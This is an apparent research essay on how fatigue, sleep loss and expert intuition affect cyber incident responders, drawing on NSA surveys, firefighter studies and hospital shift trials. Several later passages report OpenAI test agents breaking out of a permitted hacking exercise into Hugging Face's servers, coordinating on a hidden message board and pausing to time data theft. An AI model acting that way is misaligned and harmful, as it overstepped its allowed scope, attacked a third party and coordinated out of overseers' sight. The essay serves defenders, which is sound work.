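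The operators did "tactical" work, meaning they were at the keyboard inside a network, trying to achieve a particular effect there, much as a red team does. They rated their fatigue on a 20-point scale from fully alert to exhausted. They also rated frustration and five other aspects of workload, including mental effort and their own performance, on scales developed by NASA.

The tactical cyber operations that Paul and Dykstra studied lasted 5.12 hours on average. Slides from their conference talk, *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, show average fatigue rising from 6.19 to 9.47 and average frustration from 6.57 to 9.02.

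eWeek's *NSA Research Looks at How Stress Impacts Cyber-Security Operations* (2018) reported that operators were 16% more fatigued afterwards. The 16% is actually the rise as a share of the whole 20-point scale. Compared with their starting level, fatigue rose by 53% and frustration by 37%. But the average operator still finished near the middle of the scale, where the description is roughly "a little tired".

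Operations of more than five hours produced about 10% more fatigue and frustration than shorter ones, or about two points if that figure is a share of the rating scale. According to the slides, both "begin to compound after 5 hours". But five hours was close to the average length, so it may have been a convenient place to divide the data. Length also accounted for only about 4% and 13% of the variation in how much the two ratings increased (correlations of 0.21 and 0.36).

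People who volunteer for a survey about stress may not be typical. Dykstra and Paul write that staff at the first site doubted the research would change anything and were hard to recruit. Their answers led to new policies, and staff elsewhere became keen to take part. Those staff had a reason to exaggerate, but ratings of fatigue and frustration hardly differed between the four sites, which suggests that few exaggerated. The survey could still have missed operators who were too exhausted to fill in a form at the end.

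### Did their performance drop?

Accounts of the NSA research contradict each other on whether performance drops during long operations. Lynch, covering a talk by the researchers for the news site Fifth Domain, reported that performance drops after five hours of cyber operations. The researchers wrote in their slides for that talk that operators "always pull through with performance".

The slides, which are closer to the data, show almost no correlation (0.03) between operators' ratings of their own performance and the length of the operation. Their ratings fell when they were frustrated, but frustration accounted for only about 10% of the variation. The slides use the word "dropped", apparently for how much control operators felt they had over events. The abstract of Paul and Dykstra's *Understanding Operator Fatigue, Frustration, and Cognitive Workload in Tactical Cybersecurity Operations*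 mentions errors and decreased performance as a reason for doing the study, and the findings it gives are about fatigue, frustration and workload.

However, the slides also claim too much, because the survey asked operators how successful they had been and nobody compared their answers with what happened in the operation. Operators may have performed as well after eight hours as after three, or they may have made more mistakes without noticing, as people who lose sleep do in the laboratory. Dykstra and Paul suggest that a culture in which failure is not an option affected how operators rated themselves.

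The survey and the sleep experiments are therefore compatible. NSA operators noticed they were more tired after a few hours of hard work, and laboratory participants noticed they were sleepy after short nights. The findings would conflict only if the operators' confidence in their performance were a measure of how well they performed.

### From operators to responders

Most of the operations in the NSA survey would fit within one working day. The standard deviation was two hours, so few can have lasted ten hours. The survey therefore can't show what happens on a second or third day, after a night of lost sleep.

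The operators also had the advantage of planning their operations in advance and knowing when they would start. Our responder was asleep when the phone rang, and when the work ends depends on the intruder. Dykstra and Paul note that defenders are usually under less time pressure than tactical operators, except in cases such as an attack in progress, which is the situation our responder faces.

Operators and incident responders both sometimes have to hide what they are doing. Operators worry that someone will detect the operation. A 2016 study that Dykstra and Paul cite found that incident responders were stressed by having to respond urgently while taking care not to reveal themselves to an intruder who might still be watching. A team secretly monitoring an AI agent might feel the same pressure for as long as the agent remains in the network.

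Few researchers have been able to follow responders through real incidents. Dykstra and Paul explain that security staff are overworked, and that employers guard their operations centres and keep intrusions secret. Surveys of responders will probably miss some of the busiest ones, while those with a grievance may be especially willing to answer. Air Force research on cyber operators avoids part of this problem by studying a defined workforce, and it linked burnout to shift work, shift changes and long hours. But it describes months of strain, so it can't show how much people sleep or how many mistakes they make during one long intrusion.

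### Full order books in autumn 2026

In October 2026, many incident-response firms had more work than they could handle. Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli firm Sygnia, told Reuters that it turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. Most of the 16 response, technology and insurance firms Reuters surveyed reported steep increases in breaches, many between 30% and 100%. Claims Journal published the full results in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

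These firms sell incident response, so reports of overwhelming demand are good advertising for them. Their counts also differ, since some firms reported incidents and others reported requests for help. Requests can rise faster than attacks, because if a victim phones five firms and four turn it away, all five record a request for the same intrusion. Incident counts can rise more slowly than attacks, because a firm at full capacity can't record more cases.

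Not every firm saw a surge. Sophos and Huntress handled about as many incidents as in October 2025. Rapid7's count rose 41%, but its number of severe incidents stayed level. Sophos billed 23% more hours for about the same number of incidents, so its average incident must have taken more work. That extra work per incident may affect fatigue more than the number of attacks does.

Palo Alto Networks' head of incident response told Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, that investigations one consultant could once handle now need teams of five to 20 people. A firm with 100 consultants could run 100 one-person investigations at once, but only 20 with five people each, so it could run out of staff even if it received no extra calls. Larger teams make it easier to sleep in turns, provided their members aren't also working on another case. Palo Alto's subcontractors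 were already at full capacity, and the company was moving staff from other projects into incident response.

EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) reports that executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll told NBC News that some organisations seeking emergency help had been turned away, though NBC gave no count. The insurance broker Marsh warned that a place on an insurer's list of approved responders does not guarantee that anyone will be available. A small manufacturer that relies on outside help might therefore have to let its own few staff carry on alone, with less sleep.

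EconoTimes also cautions that these reports don't show how much of the extra work came from AI. Attackers clearly used AI agents in several campaigns that autumn. But Sabin reports that much of one threat-intelligence team's work in October was checking hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited newly discovered software flaws, and that many of the programs didn't work.

The evidence on sleep is anecdotal. A security chief at the software company Ivanti told Sabin that he had slept less than normal in a week when his company was hardly affected. A strategist at the Japanese company NTT told Reuters that colleagues complained of exhaustion, and an executive at Veeam mentioned unshaven faces on video calls. Nobody published hours of sleep or errors by tired staff, but many responders plausibly started their next long incident already short of sleep. In the two-week experiment, two nights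 of eight hours in bed did not seem to restore people fully, so a weekend off between cases might not be enough.

### One responder over 72 hours

Our responder at the manufacturer went to bed at 11 on Friday night, and the phone rang at 2:30. Suppose nobody else can take over, and over the next three days the responder sleeps only from 2:30 to 5:30 on Sunday and Monday mornings.

The responder's first problem on Saturday is grogginess. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, people had more lapses at five and 20 minutes after waking from a recovery night than at 55 minutes. The responder may be deciding whether to disable the backup account during those first 20 minutes.

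Van Dongen and Dinges explain that alertness depends on two processes: the need for sleep builds up with every hour awake, while the body clock promotes wakefulness, most strongly in the early evening and least in the early morning. The responder passes the limit of 15.84 hours awake at 6:20 on Saturday evening, but may feel fine because the body clock is near its peak. By two in the morning, they need sleep more and the body clock no longer helps them stay alert.

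On Sunday the responder wakes at 5:30, probably groggier than on Saturday because they have lost more sleep, and again improves during the day. Participants who stayed awake for 88 hours also performed better during the day than at night, even on the third day. A responder who feels better on Monday afternoon could therefore wrongly think they have recovered.

By 2:30 on Tuesday morning, the responder has been awake for stretches of 24, 21 and 21 hours. Together these exceed the daily limit by 18.5 hours, about as much as the four-hour group accumulated in four or five days. The comparison is rough because the researchers derived the limit from people who slept at regular times or not at all. Another group in the 88-hour experiment could nap for two hours in every 12, and their lapses increased only a little. They had 12 hours of nap time in every 72, twice as much as our responder. The responder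 would probably do worse than this group but better than the men who never slept.

The laboratory also differed from an incident in ways that could make responders perform better or worse than the participants. Participants had no caffeine, no work between tests and no intruder to deal with. The urgency of a real intrusion might keep responders more attentive or tire them faster.

| Task | Prediction | Basis |
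|---|---|---|
| Watching a live display | Fails first, worst before dawn | Repeated laboratory tests, up to 88 hours awake |
| Acting just after waking | Slow and error-prone for about 20 minutes | Tests of attention; effect on decisions inferred |
| Keeping track of several machines and times | Moderately worse | Tests up to 48 hours awake; third day inferred |
| Remembering what colleagues found on Monday | Moderately worse | Memory tests; real incidents inferred |
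| Working out how the intruder got in | Little worse at first, uncertain by Monday | A few puzzles with conflicting results |
| Dropping a wrong theory | Probably slower | Inferred from tests of memory and self-control |
| Judging whether to shut down production | Unknown, possibly worse | Extrapolation |

The evidence on lost sleep is strongest for watching a display, the easiest of the responder's tasks to give to software or a fresh colleague, and weakest for the shutdown decision, which could stop the factory or leave the intruder inside. If executives ask on Monday night whether the responder is fit to advise them, the responder can only go by their own sense of tiredness, which probably depends as much on the time of day as on lost sleep.

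## Field studies of how experts decide under pressure

Somebody has to decide whether to shut down the factory on Monday night, with little time and incomplete facts, however tired the responder is. Experiments on students are a poor guide to such choices because students lack the experience and have nothing to lose. Since the 1980s, some psychologists have instead interviewed people who make hard decisions at work and reconstructed how they made them. The best-known result is Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, which came from interviews with firefighters.

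### How a recognition-primed decision works

Suppose an experienced responder finds the manufacturer's backup account active on three more servers. The account is meant for software, the logins came at an odd hour, and the activity is spreading steadily from machine to machine. The responder has seen this combination of cues many times, usually because an intruder had stolen a password.

A responder who recognises the type of case also knows what to expect next, what to aim for and what people usually do about it. Here the responder expects the account to turn up on more servers, wants to stop the spread without halting production, and thinks first of disabling the account.

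The responder then imagines blocking the account. If this would disrupt only the nightly backup, the responder goes ahead. If it would also stop production, the responder might block the account on every server except the one that schedules production. The responder turns to another action only if no change makes the first one workable, and never compares several options side by side.

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a commander whose crew had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign. He thought of the standard harness, imagined turning her over to strap it on from the front, and rejected it as too dangerous. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind, and ordered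 one. All this took him less than a minute. But when he imagined using the belt, he didn't consider that it was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. The woman slipped out of it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a simple rope would have worked better.

Experts can also realize they have misread a situation when events don't match their expectations. In another case, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was growing very hot and very quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but the researchers think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect did not fit an ordinary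 house fire.

### Twenty-six fire commanders

The 26 officers interviewed for this research, which the US Army commissioned, had an average of 23 years' experience. They described 32 difficult or unusual incidents, generally in two-hour interviews. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and, for each point where the officer could have acted differently, asked what the officer had noticed, what other options they had seen and why they chose as they did. The interviewers first looked for signs that the officer had followed a rule or deliberately compared options, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found neither.

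Commanders rarely felt they had chosen between options. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the first fire chief Klein interviewed warned that the conversation would be short because he didn't make decisions.

| How the commander decided | 29 incidents lasting up to 12 hours | Week-long fire |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 114 | 10 |
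| Remembered one particular past case | 3 | 0 |
| Compared options | 10 | 8 |
| Devised a new option | 7 | 4 |
| Total decisions | 134 | 22 |

The commanders made 127 of the 156 decisions (81%) by recognition, counting the three based on a particular past case. They made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute.

The right-hand column is the most relevant to days-long intrusions because it covers a fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain. Half of the incidents were under control within about two hours. Recognition accounted for only 45% of decisions at this fire, compared with 87% elsewhere. The local firefighters had never faced anything like it, and they made many decisions in groups, sometimes over several hours. Several departments were involved, and at first nobody was clearly in charge.

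A single fire can't show which of these circumstances made the difference, but a long automated intrusion could easily combine all of them. Responders would then spend less time recognising situations and more time comparing possibilities, which relies on working memory, and losing sleep impairs working memory.

The percentages are also less precise than they look. Commanders usually couldn't name an alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest one before they could count a decision. The team did not measure whether independent coders would classify the decisions the same way. Four incidents were more than five years old, and an officer who weighed two options for ten seconds might not remember the one he dropped. Some fire departments chose which officers the researchers could meet. The researchers recorded how commanders decided but did not score whether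 they decided well, so the results are good evidence that experienced people rely on recognition but weak evidence that they are right to do so.

### When to trust a hunch

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, worked with Klein for several years to find out when experts' intuitions can be trusted. They had expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that this was by then close to a consensus among researchers on expertise.

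Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that an infant is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test is positive, and they soon learn whether they were right. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any reliable public clue to a share's future would already have changed its price. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but use cues that improve their chances.

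People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

A responder's confidence is not a reliable sign that a judgment is correct. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, even if it is weak and repetitive. Five alerts triggered by the same login may therefore make a responder much more confident than one alert would, even though the other four add almost no evidence.

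### What responders never find out

Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for people in one profession to have skill at some tasks and none at others, and this is probably true of intrusion work. The table applies their two conditions to five judgements a responder might make. Its entries are inferences from the nature of the work, not measurements.

| Judgement | Are there reliable cues? | Does the responder learn the answer? |
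|---|---|---|
| Is this a known attack tool? | Usually | Often within hours, once someone analyses it |
| Will disabling this account stop production? | Yes, for someone who knows the company | Within minutes |
| Is this alert harmless? | Often | Seldom, after wrongly dismissing it |
| Has the intruder gone? | Few | Perhaps weeks later, perhaps never |
| What will an AI agent try next? | Unclear, and new models may behave differently | Rarely so far |

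Without feedback on the attacks they dismiss, analysts can look much better than they are, even to themselves. Suppose an analyst faces 20 real attacks in a year, catches 10 and dismisses 10. If only two of the dismissed attacks ever come to light, the analyst seems to have caught 10 of 12, or 83%, when the true figure is 50%. The analyst also can't learn which cues pointed to the other eight.

Responders also differ in how much practice they get. A consultant who moves between victims may see dozens of serious intrusions, while the manufacturer's own responder may see one every few years.

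### Watch the intruder or act at once?

Researchers have begun to use Klein's methods on cyber incidents. For *Cyber incident response decision making* (2021), Groenendaal, Barjas and Helsloot interviewed six consultants for 45 to 60 minutes each. Four of the consultants had more than ten years' experience. All six said their first advice to a client was usually to watch the intruder and delay eviction until they had found every way in. Acting too early would show the intruder what defenders could see.

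Most of them also recalled a case in which waiting had led to avoidable theft or damage. One consultant had persuaded an Asian telecoms company, against its first instinct, to leave an intruder alone for the time being. The intruder downloaded 500 gigabytes of data overnight. The consultant later thought it would have been better to remove the program the intruder had used, but still worried that doing so would have driven the intruder into hiding.

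*Understanding the Critical Role of Expert Intuition in Cyber Incident Response* (Schaltegger, Ambuehl and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a larger set of 23 interviews, describes almost the opposite habit. The responders gathered just enough evidence to begin containment, then used the time this gave them for deeper analysis. They built provisional stories from a few cues, looked for what matched a known attack or departed from normal behaviour, and considered possible responses one at a time.

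The two groups may have been describing different stages of an intrusion. The consultants in the Dutch study usually arrive late, when ransomware has already encrypted the network or a spy has been there for months, and they were mostly discussing when to remove an intruder permanently. They too would act at once if they caught an intruder early or expected ransomware to start within hours. Both groups want to gain time, but they disagree about whether it is safer to do so by isolating machines or by leaving the intruder undisturbed.

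*Developing decision support for cybersecurity threat and incident managers* reports two rounds of interviews with ten professionals at three financial institutions. The interviewees found it hard to keep the wider business in mind while investigating the details of an attack. The researchers worked with the institutions on a memory aid that adds prompts for critical thinking to the usual response steps.

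All of this evidence comes from the memories of a few dozen people. Consultants can recall mistakes they discovered, but not intruders they never noticed. Interviewers also seek out people with successful careers, so they rarely hear from those who used the same intuition and failed.

The wider literature doesn't fill the gap. *SoK*, by Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026), reviews what influences incident response. They selected 105 studies from 457 publications, excluding military research and work solely on detection, analysis or recovery, and present their list of influences as a basis for hypotheses that others could test. *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) found a gap specifically around decision making, and suggested that small groups of analysts probably pass on their own unwritten rules for reasoning.

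### What changes when the intruder is an AI agent

Recognition should still help when agents reuse known techniques, as they did in the ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated. Logging in with a stolen password leaves much the same traces whether a person or a program does it, so an experienced responder can disable the account without first working out who or what the intruder is.

The consultants' preference for watching looks riskier, though. At Hugging Face, the agents would have taken over several clusters while a team waited overnight to learn more.

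Experience could mislead responders more seriously when many agents act in parallel, because responders try to fit the evidence into one story about a single intruder or coordinated group. On 11 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found a way to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and agents working on separate exercises repeated it. Another agent used a different flaw to read part of a server's memory, and others used a third to run commands. A responder who assumed a single intruder might conclude that this person had forgotten what they had already stolen and kept changing methods for no reason.

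Blocking one route would also reveal little about the others. If activity stopped on that server, the responder might conclude that their theory was right while agents continued elsewhere. Even a general lull could mislead the responder, because the agents might have paused deliberately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent asking the others to hold off while it prepared to copy data, and the others deciding to wait.

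A harmless explanation is especially tempting when it is usually correct. Groenendaal and colleagues give the example of an application that fails during scheduled maintenance, where a responder may blame the maintenance and overlook an attack. An AI agent's actions can also look harmless, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that whenever the intruder issued a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that tests a command without carrying it out. A responder could easily mistake this for a careful engineer checking permissions.

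Investigators also use an intruder's habits as cues. Regular hours may suggest where the intruder lives, and a pause at night may give defenders a chance to act. Agents that work around the clock show neither pattern, although a person directing them may still keep regular hours.

The attacker's motive is just as uncertain. A responder would normally expect an intruder at a technology company to want money, secrets or disruption, and would first guard the systems such an intruder would target. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI found that many kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had obtained the correct answers to their exercises, on the mistaken assumption that the scoring also required proof of how they had solved them. Responders could not reasonably have guessed this from the logs.

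Some of the consultants' warning signs may also stop being useful. One consultant told Groenendaal and colleagues that a change in the attacker's tactics was a reason to reconsider the situation and act. With hundreds of agents trying different methods, tactics would appear to change constantly. A team that followed the rule would act almost immediately, which might be right, but the rule would no longer help it judge when to act.

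These predictions rely heavily on one incident, in which the agents were taking a test. Agents directed by a criminal might behave more like an ordinary gang, with a clear target and a reason to stop once they were paid.

### Judging the decision of 27 June

The on-call staff at OpenAI may have made a recognition-primed decision when they let a hacking test continue after a port sweep. The sweep fitted the familiar pattern of such a test, and the usual action would be to identify the source and let the test run.

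The agents' message board on the package server, which the staff had also found, fitted the pattern less well. Hardly anybody could have had the practice with such behaviour that Kahneman and Klein require, because an agent had left the first message on that server on 12 May, less than seven weeks earlier. With that practice, an expert might have reacted like the firefighter in the hot, quiet house. OpenAI doesn't describe the staff's reasoning, and it is also possible that they discussed several options at length or followed a policy on when to stop a test.

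Readers who know what happened in July can easily judge the staff too harshly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gets the sequence of events right, but its headline calls the signals "warning signs" in light of what happened later. On Saturday 27 June, the staff had to deal with those signals alongside whatever else came up, and most port sweeps from a hacking test presumably lead to nothing.

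Suppose, for illustration, that on-call staff see 50 such sweeps a year and one is the start of a serious break-in. Staff who let every test continue will be right 49 times and feel more confident each time. Stopping all 50 might still be the better policy if stopping a test wastes a few hours and a break-in causes months of work. Whoever runs the tests should make that comparison in advance, because a person on call at the weekend sees only one sweep at a time.

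*Perspectives on Human Error* similarly describes how researchers traced pilots' misreadings of their instruments to design features that made the mistakes predictable. The equivalent question for OpenAI is why a forbidden route out of the test looked so much like permitted hacking. A fair test of the staff's judgement would give the same evidence to other responders who don't know the outcome, mix in cases that proved harmless, and count how many of the cases they would have stopped.

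### Helping a team drop its first explanation

A team that fixes on its first explanation tends to fit new facts into it. The easiest remedy is to write down what would prove the explanation wrong, and by when. The commander at a plastics factory fire set himself a similar test in his head. He expected the smoke to turn white within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were hitting the source of the fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was further inside.

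The manufacturer's responder could write that, if the intruder depends on the backup account, all suspicious logins should stop within ten minutes of disabling it. If they continue, the team needs another explanation. On 27 June, if the agents were only doing their exercise, none of them should have had administrator rights on the package server. Anyone who checked might have found the access they had gained the evening before. That check is easy to pick out in hindsight, but at the time the staff could have chosen a dozen others. The evidence for writing down such predictions comes from cases like the plastics fire rather than controlled trials, but doing so takes only a minute or two.

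Bringing in a reviewer from outside the team takes more time. At least two of the six consultants recommended a devil's advocate, either someone with no part in the case or someone less involved in the analysis, such as the response coordinator. Groenendaal and colleagues present this as advice from experience that still needs testing. A newcomer at a shift change may sometimes fill this role. The reviewer needs a briefing, and if that takes 20 minutes, agents working at the pace of 11 July would take more than 100 actions in the meantime. The team could isolate the most exposed machines before the review. The reviewer also needs to hear the raw facts before the team's theory, or they may adopt that theory.

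Klein's premortem is a way to get doubts from the team itself. Before the manufacturer's team evicts the intruder, its leader would say, "It's Friday, and the intruder is back." Everyone then has two minutes to write down why, and reads out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. Someone might mention a second stolen account, or malware in the backups. Kahneman and Klein explain that people tend to keep doubts to themselves once an organisation has committed to a plan. They cite research from 1989 in which people thought of more criticisms when told that an outcome was certain. A longer list may still miss the right criticism, and they report no trial of whether premortems improve teams' decisions.

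Realistic exercises can provide the missing feedback, because the organisers know everything the attacker did and can show responders what they missed. Without that feedback, the security team that never responded in the CISA exercise might have gone on believing that its network was safe. Exercises also need to include harmless but unusual activity, or participants will learn to treat every strange login as an attack. To prepare people for automated intrusions, organisers would also have to use several AI agents at once and replace them as new models appear, because cues learned from one model may not work for the next.

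The closest example of training built on experts' intuition comes from neonatal nursing. Researchers interviewed nurses about specific cases and found signs of infection that were missing from the medical literature, some of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. They confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme. Kahneman and Klein report that the programme spread widely among nurses, but they don't say whether those nurses caught more infections. Researchers could similarly ask the responders at Hugging Face and OpenAI which details first seemed wrong to them.

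Nuclear operators have practised in simulators for decades, but even in their field there is little evidence on fixation. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis studied how much crews with highly prescriptive written procedures still had to diagnose for themselves in two simulated emergencies. Andersen and colleagues (2018), in *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, write that little is known about whether procedures and checklists reduce bias in an emergency or make it worse. If an incident plan tells responders to consider other explanations, they could mark that step as done without considering any.

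The simplest remedy wouldn't be hard to test. Researchers could give several teams the same simulated intrusion with a tempting but wrong explanation, ask half of them to write down what would disprove that explanation, and time how long each team takes to abandon it. They would also have to include teams whose first explanation is correct, because a method that makes people drop correct explanations as readily as wrong ones would only slow them down.

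## Trials of shift length, breaks and naps

Writing down what would disprove a theory may help a tired team catch its mistake, but it won't reduce the team's fatigue, as shorter shifts might. The strongest trials of shorter shifts took place in US hospitals, where doctors in training have traditionally worked 24 hours or more at a stretch.

### Four interns instead of three

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules for interns (doctors in their first year of training) in two intensive care units in Boston. On the old schedule, three interns shared the work, and each stayed overnight every third night, with up to 34 scheduled hours in a row. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work, each for about 16 hours at most at a time, and the scheduled week was just over 60 hours instead of about 80.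 Each intern worked both schedules, one in each unit, in combinations chosen at random.

Doctors followed the interns day and night to record suspected errors, and two reviewers who didn't know which schedule the intern was working classified each one. Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the old schedule and 100.1 on the new one, a drop of 26%.

Serious diagnostic errors fell most, from 18.6 to 3.3, though the second figure comes from only three errors. Diagnosis is the part of an intern's job most like working out how an intruder got in. The drop is larger than laboratory tests of reasoning would suggest, perhaps because doctors also have to gather the facts they reason from. In one case, an intern did not examine a patient's back and missed a rash that pointed to Lyme disease.

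Colleagues caught more than half of the interns' serious errors before they reached a patient. Across the units as a whole, preventable injuries were equally common on both schedules, although the trial was too small to detect a modest difference. An analyst working a night shift alone has no colleagues there to catch mistakes.

### Trials that relaxed the limits

In 2011 the body that accredits US medical training programmes banned shifts longer than 16 hours for first-year doctors. Two large trials, FIRST and iCOMPARE, then exempted some programmes from the ban and compared them with programmes that kept it.

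The FIRST trial of surgery found no difference in deaths or serious complications. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, point out that most first-year surgical trainees spend a minority of their time in the operating theatre. Even a very tired trainee might therefore have little effect on how operations turn out.

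iCOMPARE randomly assigned 63 internal-medicine programmes to keep the limits or to drop them within an 80-hour week. Between the year before the trial and the trial year, the share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.7% to 12.2% in programmes with limits, and from 12.6% to 12.5% in those without. The researchers had decided beforehand that dropping the limits would count as acceptable if it made this change worse by less than one percentage point. It passed narrowly, since the data were compatible with a difference of up to 0.93 points. But one point would mean an extra death for every 100 patients, so the trial can't rule out a difference that hospitals would care about.

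The two groups also slept almost the same amount. Basner, Asch and colleagues (2019), in *Sleep and Alertness in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine*, tracked 398 interns for two weeks. Those without shift limits averaged 6.85 hours of sleep a day, about ten minutes less than the 7.03 hours for those with limits. According to Long, in *Do Longer Shifts Affect Residents’ Sleep or Patient Safety?*, interns without limits slept over an hour less when on call but caught up on days off. iCOMPARE is therefore decent evidence about the effects of limiting shift length, but weak evidence about what happens when people get much less sleep. Responders in a week-long intrusion may have no days off to catch up.

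In 2017, after the FIRST results, the accrediting body allowed first-year doctors to work 24 to 28 hours in a row again.

### More sleep, more patients, more errors

ROSTERS, a later study by some of the researchers from the 2004 trial, took place in six children's intensive care units. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of 16 hours or less, in random order. Doctors made 23% more errors on the shorter shifts, although the researchers had expected fewer. Adjusting for differences between units and periods raised the increase to 53%.

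| | 2004 trial | ROSTERS |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sleep on shorter shifts | Nearly an hour a day | About half an hour a day |
| Patients per doctor | Kept about the same | Rose from 6.7 to 8.8 |
| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, long shifts | 136.0 | 79.0 |
| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, shorter shifts | 100.1 | 97.1 |

Fatigue can't easily explain the extra errors, because the doctors were more alert. Rahman, Sullivan and colleagues report in *Extended Work Shifts and Neurobehavioral Performance in Resident-Physicians* that the doctors' lapses of attention on a ten-minute reaction test fell from 6.8 to 2.9. But each doctor worked fewer hours, and the units had fewer doctors present to share the patients. In 2004 the fourth intern had prevented this drop in staffing.

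Of the six units, errors rose in the three with the most patients per doctor at the start and fell in the one with the fewest. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* reports a range from four or five patients per doctor in one unit to ten in another. Doctors on the shorter shifts also handed over more patients each evening, which can lose information, but this happened in all six units and errors rose in only three.

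Workload is the most plausible explanation, but the trial doesn't prove it. When the researchers adjusted for patients per doctor, the shorter shifts appeared to cut errors by almost half. When they sorted workload into three bands instead, the shorter shifts appeared to increase errors by 32%. Because the result depends so much on how the researchers adjusted for workload, it is only a lead for further research.

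Rahman and colleagues also found that the number of serious errors doctors made was about 1% higher for each additional lapse on the reaction test. If lapses caused those errors, 3.9 fewer lapses would prevent about 4% of them, far too few to offset the increase in the trial.

Adding more studies doesn't settle whether shorter shifts reduce patient deaths. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025) reviewed 108 studies, including eight randomised trials, in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*. In the trials they could pool, shorter shifts had no clear effect on deaths. When they pooled all studies of shifts of 16 hours or less, the odds of death were 16% lower, but most of these studies compared patients before and after a rule changed, and treatment may have improved in the meantime.

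The trials also measured different outcomes. The 2004 trial and ROSTERS mainly counted serious errors, including many that colleagues caught in time, while FIRST and iCOMPARE counted deaths and other harm to patients. A schedule could affect serious errors much more than it affects harm. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* recommends separating harmless errors from injuries and deaths.

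ROSTERS is a reason not to shorten incident responders' shifts without adding people. A rested responder with too many compromised servers to investigate will probably miss things too, though nobody knows how many servers add as much work as two extra patients.

### Accidents late in a shift and late in the week

Accident records from other workplaces show how risk varies with shift schedules. *Shift and night work and long working hours*, a systematic review, reports that accident risk rises after the eighth hour of a shift and is twice as high at around 12 hours as at eight. IOSH's *Effects of shift work on health* adds that risk rises over the first four shifts in a row, and more steeply on nights than on days. Four 12-hour nights in a row, a natural way to staff a long incident, would combine all three risk factors.

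Reviews of long shifts draw largely on the same few original studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The reviews also count injuries, and a tired factory worker's injury may not have much in common with a responder's failure to notice a login.

Weekly hours also seem to matter. *Burnout and fatigue amongst internal medicine residents* describes an eight-year study of more than 4,800 senior trainees, who reported more medical errors when they worked over 48 hours a week. The risk doubled above 60 hours. But the trainees reported their own errors and may have worked longest in weeks with the sickest patients. A UK study that compared working weeks directly, cited in *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, found that interns limited to 48 hours made fewer errors than those limited to 56.

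### Breaks, changes of task and naps

*Shift work, safety and productivity* (2003) reports that safety also declines with time since the last break. It suggests that a long night shift with frequent breaks might be safer than a shorter one with few.

If someone's only problem is that they have watched for too long, a change of task may work about as well as rest, as a phone call did for Mackworth's observers. Two analysts on a night shift could swap between the live display and the alert queue every half-hour. This would take little effort, but nobody seems to have tested whether it would catch more attacks. The same rule would probably be a mistake for a responder halfway through tracing an intruder's steps, because they would lose their place.

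The evidence on naps conflicts. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that sleeping while on call does not stop doctors' performance from declining, and warn that it can leave them groggy on waking. But in the 88-hour laboratory experiment, regular naps largely prevented the rise in lapses.

Participants in the laboratory could take those naps without interruption, whereas a doctor on call sleeps only when the ward is quiet and may have to get up at any moment. If that explains the difference, a responder who naps should have their phone off and a colleague covering all their work.

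The benefit in the 2004 trial may also have come partly from naps. AHRQ (2004), the US health-research agency that helped fund the trial, noted that interns were encouraged to nap before night shifts. The trial therefore tested shorter shifts, naps and an extra intern together.

Grogginess tends to be worse after deep sleep, and people who are short of sleep sleep more deeply. A nap on the third night may therefore leave a responder groggier than the same nap on the first. If the manufacturer's team needs advice at five on whether to stop production, someone should wake the responder at about four, because grogginess can last longer than 20 minutes.

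### Fixed nights, rotation, on-call cover and time zones

Some employees always work nights and others rotate. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Hours of work* distinguishes slow rotation, in which people work a week each of nights, evenings and mornings, from quick rotation, in which they change shifts after one to three days.

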